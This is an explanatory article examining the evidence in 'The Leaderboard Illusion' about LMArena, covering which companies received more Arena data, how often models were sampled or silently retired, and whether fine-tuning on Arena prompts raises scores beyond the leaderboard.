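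A leaderboard's first place also results from selection, because it goes to the highest of many noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 fixed benchmarks, without considering private variants. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again and measured how much the winners' scores exceeded their scores on the full benchmark. After rescaling to the benchmark's full size, the excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, it was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

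## Did some companies get more Arena data, and did it help them?

Each Arena battle sends a user's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model behind an API can keep the prompts it receives. These prompts show what Arena users ask, but not which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues argue that a few large companies received far more of this data than others and could have used it to raise their scores.

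Four things determine a provider's share:

- How many private variants it tests. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
- The sampling rate of its models.
- How long its models stay in battles before the Arena retires them.
- Whether it hosts its own models. A company that does receives every prompt sent to them. If another firm hosted the models, the provider could ask LMArena for 20% of the data involving them, including votes.

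### Who received how much

The public leaderboard history records the number of battles for each model. From these counts, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. They also estimate that proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, 83 open-weight models (with downloadable parameters but a restricted licence) received 29.7%, and 41 open-source models (with a permissive licence) received 8.9%.

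Proprietary models received more data partly because there were more of them, about 119 of the 243 models. The average proprietary model also received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one. The gap between large and small organisations is much wider. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of academic and non-profit labs such as the Allen Institute for AI and Stanford. Meta is among these four even though its Llama models are open-weight, so a company's size seems to matter more than its choice of licence.

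LMArena objected that the paper put open models' share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only open-source models. Adding open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number, so much of the disagreement is about what "open" means. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) describes its figure as the share of battles "involving an open model", but that wording is probably loose. If models were paired at random, a 38.6% share of appearances would put an open model in about 62% of battles.

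The estimates measure how many prompts reached each provider's models, and nobody outside the companies knows how many they kept. They exclude private variants, so they probably understate the share of prompts that went to companies testing many variants. They also exclude the data that LMArena gave away. By spring 2025, it had released 1.5 million user prompts for research. OpenAI's estimated share comes to about 1.2 million of the roughly 6 million requests the Arena had sent to models. A small lab could therefore get a similar number of prompts for free, though it had to wait for their release.

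### How often the Arena showed each model

With about 40 public models in regular use, equal sampling would put each in about 5% of battles. Singh and colleagues found that the highest daily sampling rate was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but only about 3.3% for Allen AI and Reka.

These peaks come from small samples. Google's came from a private variant called "enigma", which appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the researchers' script recorded on January 31, 2025. OpenAI's came from GPT-4.5, which appeared in 34 of 100 battles just after its launch. Chance could move OpenAI's figure between about 25% and 44%, but could not explain a gap as large as the one between OpenAI and Allen AI.

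A bigger problem is that using the maximum favours companies with more models, because each model adds more days on which a high rate could occur. Google had 25 models in the sample and Reka had one. A maximum also reflects an unusual day. None of Google's public models ever exceeded 11%, and Anthropic's rates ranged from under 2% for an older model to 16% for one that had just come out.

Comparing new models on the same day is fairer. On March 19, 2025, a private variant from Meta appeared in 27 of 151 battles, while a model Allen AI had released that month appeared in 5. If newness alone set the rate, the two should have appeared about equally often. This is only one pair on one day, but it supports the suspicion raised in the paper better than the peaks do.

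LMArena says that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users want access to them. It also shows new models more often so that their scores settle quickly. The second reason makes statistical sense, and the alternative that Singh and colleagues recommend would have a similar effect. They want the site to use a rule that its own team proposed in 2024, which shows a pair of models in proportion to

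√(Σ/n) − √(Σ/(n+1))

where n is the number of votes on that pair so far and Σ measures how variable the results are. The expression estimates how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty. If two pairs are equally variable, a pair with 100 votes would come up about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000.

However, the rule gives no bonus for being near the top. LMArena shows leading models more often, which makes the site more pleasant to use but also gives their makers more data, and this may help them stay in the lead. The Arena weights votes, which can keep unequal sampling from biasing the scores, but rarely shown models still have wider margins of error.

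### Which models the Arena retired

Singh and colleagues report that the Arena had "silently" retired 205 of the 243 models, while its code listed only 47 as retired. They counted a model as retired if it averaged 10 or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025. The retirement rates were 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source models.

The figure of 205 seems to include models on the official list. The three rates add up to about 205 models without a separate official group. "The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that 64% of the silently retired models were open. That would be 131 out of 205, but the study covers only 124 open models. According to its appendix, about 30% of proprietary models and 2.4% of open-weight ones were on the official list, or about 38 in all. Subtracting those leaves about 167 silent retirements, and 64% of 167 is 107,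 which fits the other figures.

This correction lowers the headline number but strengthens the complaint about unequal treatment. The Arena silently retired about half of the proprietary models and nearly nine in ten open ones. One possible reason for the gap is that companies often shut down the APIs of old proprietary models, which forces the Arena to remove them. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the models' age or strength, and a leaderboard has the most reason to drop old, weak models.

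LMArena's rules for retiring models made individual decisions hard to check. It could retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered better models at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues point out that "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition is enough. Price is also an odd criterion for models that the Arena often hosts for free.

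### How a retirement can change other models' ranks

A retired model's score is based on the prompts users sent while it was active. To show why this matters, Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four invented models, A to D. The first 1,000 battles used mostly one type of prompt, and the rest used mostly another.

On the first type of prompt, B beats D 90% of the time and C beats D 70% of the time. On the second type, D beats B 80% of the time and C 90% of the time. If all four models stay, the scores reflect both types of prompt. If the operator retires D halfway through, the scores of B and C still include their early wins over D, but neither model faces D on the prompts it handles well. Model A's score also suffers, because A would have beaten D even more often in the second half. B and C therefore score too high and A and D too low, even though A, B and C took part throughout.

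The researchers chose win rates that reverse sharply, so the simulation shows that this can happen, but not how large the effect is on the real leaderboard. Prompts on the Arena have changed. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In May 2026, Arena also began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats, where prompts tend to be longer and harder. Models retired before those battles began have no votes from them. To measure the effect, Arena would have to put some retired models back into battles, as LMSYS once did with an old version of GPT-4.

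A second simulation, with seven models, shows that rankings become unreliable when too few pairs of models battle each other. This is less worrying in practice because a retired model's past battles stay in the record and still link it to the models that remained. Singh and colleagues don't show that the real network of battles has split into unconnected groups.

### Training a model on Arena data

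To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a 7-billion-parameter language model from Cohere. They made three versions with the same setup and about 166,000 training examples each. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

The researchers then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

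| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's widely quoted "112%" is the relative increase in the model's win rate against Llama, which rose 26.4 percentage points, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model went from losing about three in four comparisons to drawing level. Most of the gain came from the first 30% of Arena data. The same data would probably help a leading model much less, because this model started so far behind.

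MMLU scores did not improve, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. One knowledge test is not enough to support that conclusion, because a model could become better at explaining, writing or following instructions without scoring higher on MMLU.

It is also unclear which part of the Arena data helped the model. Fine-tuning needs answers as well as prompts, and Arena conversations contain answers from many strong models. Some of the gain may come from imitating those answers. A company that only logs prompts through its API doesn't get its rivals' answers, so the experiment may not show how much those logs would help.

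LMArena's main objection is that the test used no human votes. ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so LMArena argues that the result does not support any claim about Arena scores. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate with the Arena's at 0.986. That correlation may vary with the models compared. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected human votes on ten models, the correlation with ArenaHard was 0.85.

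A stand-in for human votes may correlate highly with them among finished models but stop working once someone trains a model to do well on it. Members of the Arena's own team, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), found an example in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They studied reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences and then guide the training of a chatbot. They trained chatbots with different reward models and put them on the Arena. Among the best reward models, those with higher scores on a standard benchmark produced chatbots that did worse with voters. A similar test with human voters could have settled LMArena's objection, but Singh and colleagues report none for their three models.

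### Do users keep asking the same things?

Old prompts are most useful to a company if new ones resemble them. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single prompts that the Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Removing duplicates within each month shrank the collection by 20% on average. Of the December 2024 prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day, even with a looser definition of a duplicate. Many of the rest were greetings or popular test questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". Many repeats within a day came from one user trying the same prompt on several pairs of models.

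The two studies roughly agree that most prompts are new, so memorising old ones would help only a little, especially as Arena removes some duplicates, such as greetings, before it calculates the scores. A company could gain more by learning which languages, topics and styles are common, and it could do that even if few prompts repeat exactly.

### Does tuning for votes make models better?

There is no proof that any named company trained on its Arena data to raise its rank. Singh and colleagues think it likely, given how much a high rank is worth. In their abstract, they go further and write that the Arena's practices "result in overfitting", meaning that models improve on the Arena without improving elsewhere. The heading "overfitting risk" in their conference slides fits the evidence better, though they also write there that more data "enables" overfitting.

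There is better evidence that companies can tune for votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview that Willison (2025) quoted that it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick to rank near the top. He did not say that Meta had used Arena data.

Arena votes can also raise a score without improving any model. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) used up to 1.5 million votes to train a router, which sends each prompt to the existing model most likely to win. In January 2025 the router took first place on the Arena, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. The result came from human voters, but the router's makers belonged to the Arena's team and had more vote data than an ordinary provider would receive.

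Such skills may not carry over to other tasks. In *RouteLLM* (2024), routers trained only on Arena data did about as badly as random choice on MMLU and on maths problems, because most of the questions were unlike those on the Arena. Adding a few suitable examples greatly improved the results on MMLU, so the Arena data was too narrow but did no lasting harm.

Evidence is mixed on whether the models people prefer are also better in other ways. In *RSI Arena*, models that had improved more on benchmarks also tended to get higher human ratings, with a correlation of 0.73. But the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers, so a company could gain votes by making its model wordier. Frick, Li and colleagues found a related problem in programming. Many reward models began to pick worse code as the number of answers to choose from grew, because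 a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong answer that looked good.

Style is also hard to separate from quality. A clear layout may help readers or merely impress them, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting site, notes that LMArena's earlier work on style could not separate these effects. None of these experiments combined training a model on Arena data, having people vote on it and testing a broad range of its other abilities. Researchers would need to do all three to find out whether such training produces better models or only more popular ones.

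### The present rules

Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles, which was one of the paper's demands and which LMArena promised in mid-2025. Singh and colleagues also wanted the list to include models that the site counts as active but hardly ever shows, and Arena's policy does not mention those.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposed that Arena retire the lowest-scoring 30% of each group of models (proprietary, open-weight and open-source), so that no group loses more than its share. Arena has not adopted this proposal. It reserves the right to retire models for reasons such as the release of a newer model in the same series or the availability of cheaper and better models from several providers.

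Under Arena's policy, a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The April 30, 2026 version gave the example of sampling new or leading models more often. Arena has since removed the example but can still make such adjustments. It has not committed to the sampling rule that Singh and colleagues recommend, or to reporting regularly how often each model appears.

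The rules on sharing data have become less specific. In 2024 LMSYS shared up to 20% of a private model's votes with its provider, and said it limited public releases to reduce the risk of overfitting. In 2025 LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, without the conversations. Under the current policy, LMArena promises the public only "portions" of the data. Providers that test unreleased models receive conversation data to help improve those models, and the policy sets no percentage limit. A company that tests more private variants can therefore still collect more data.
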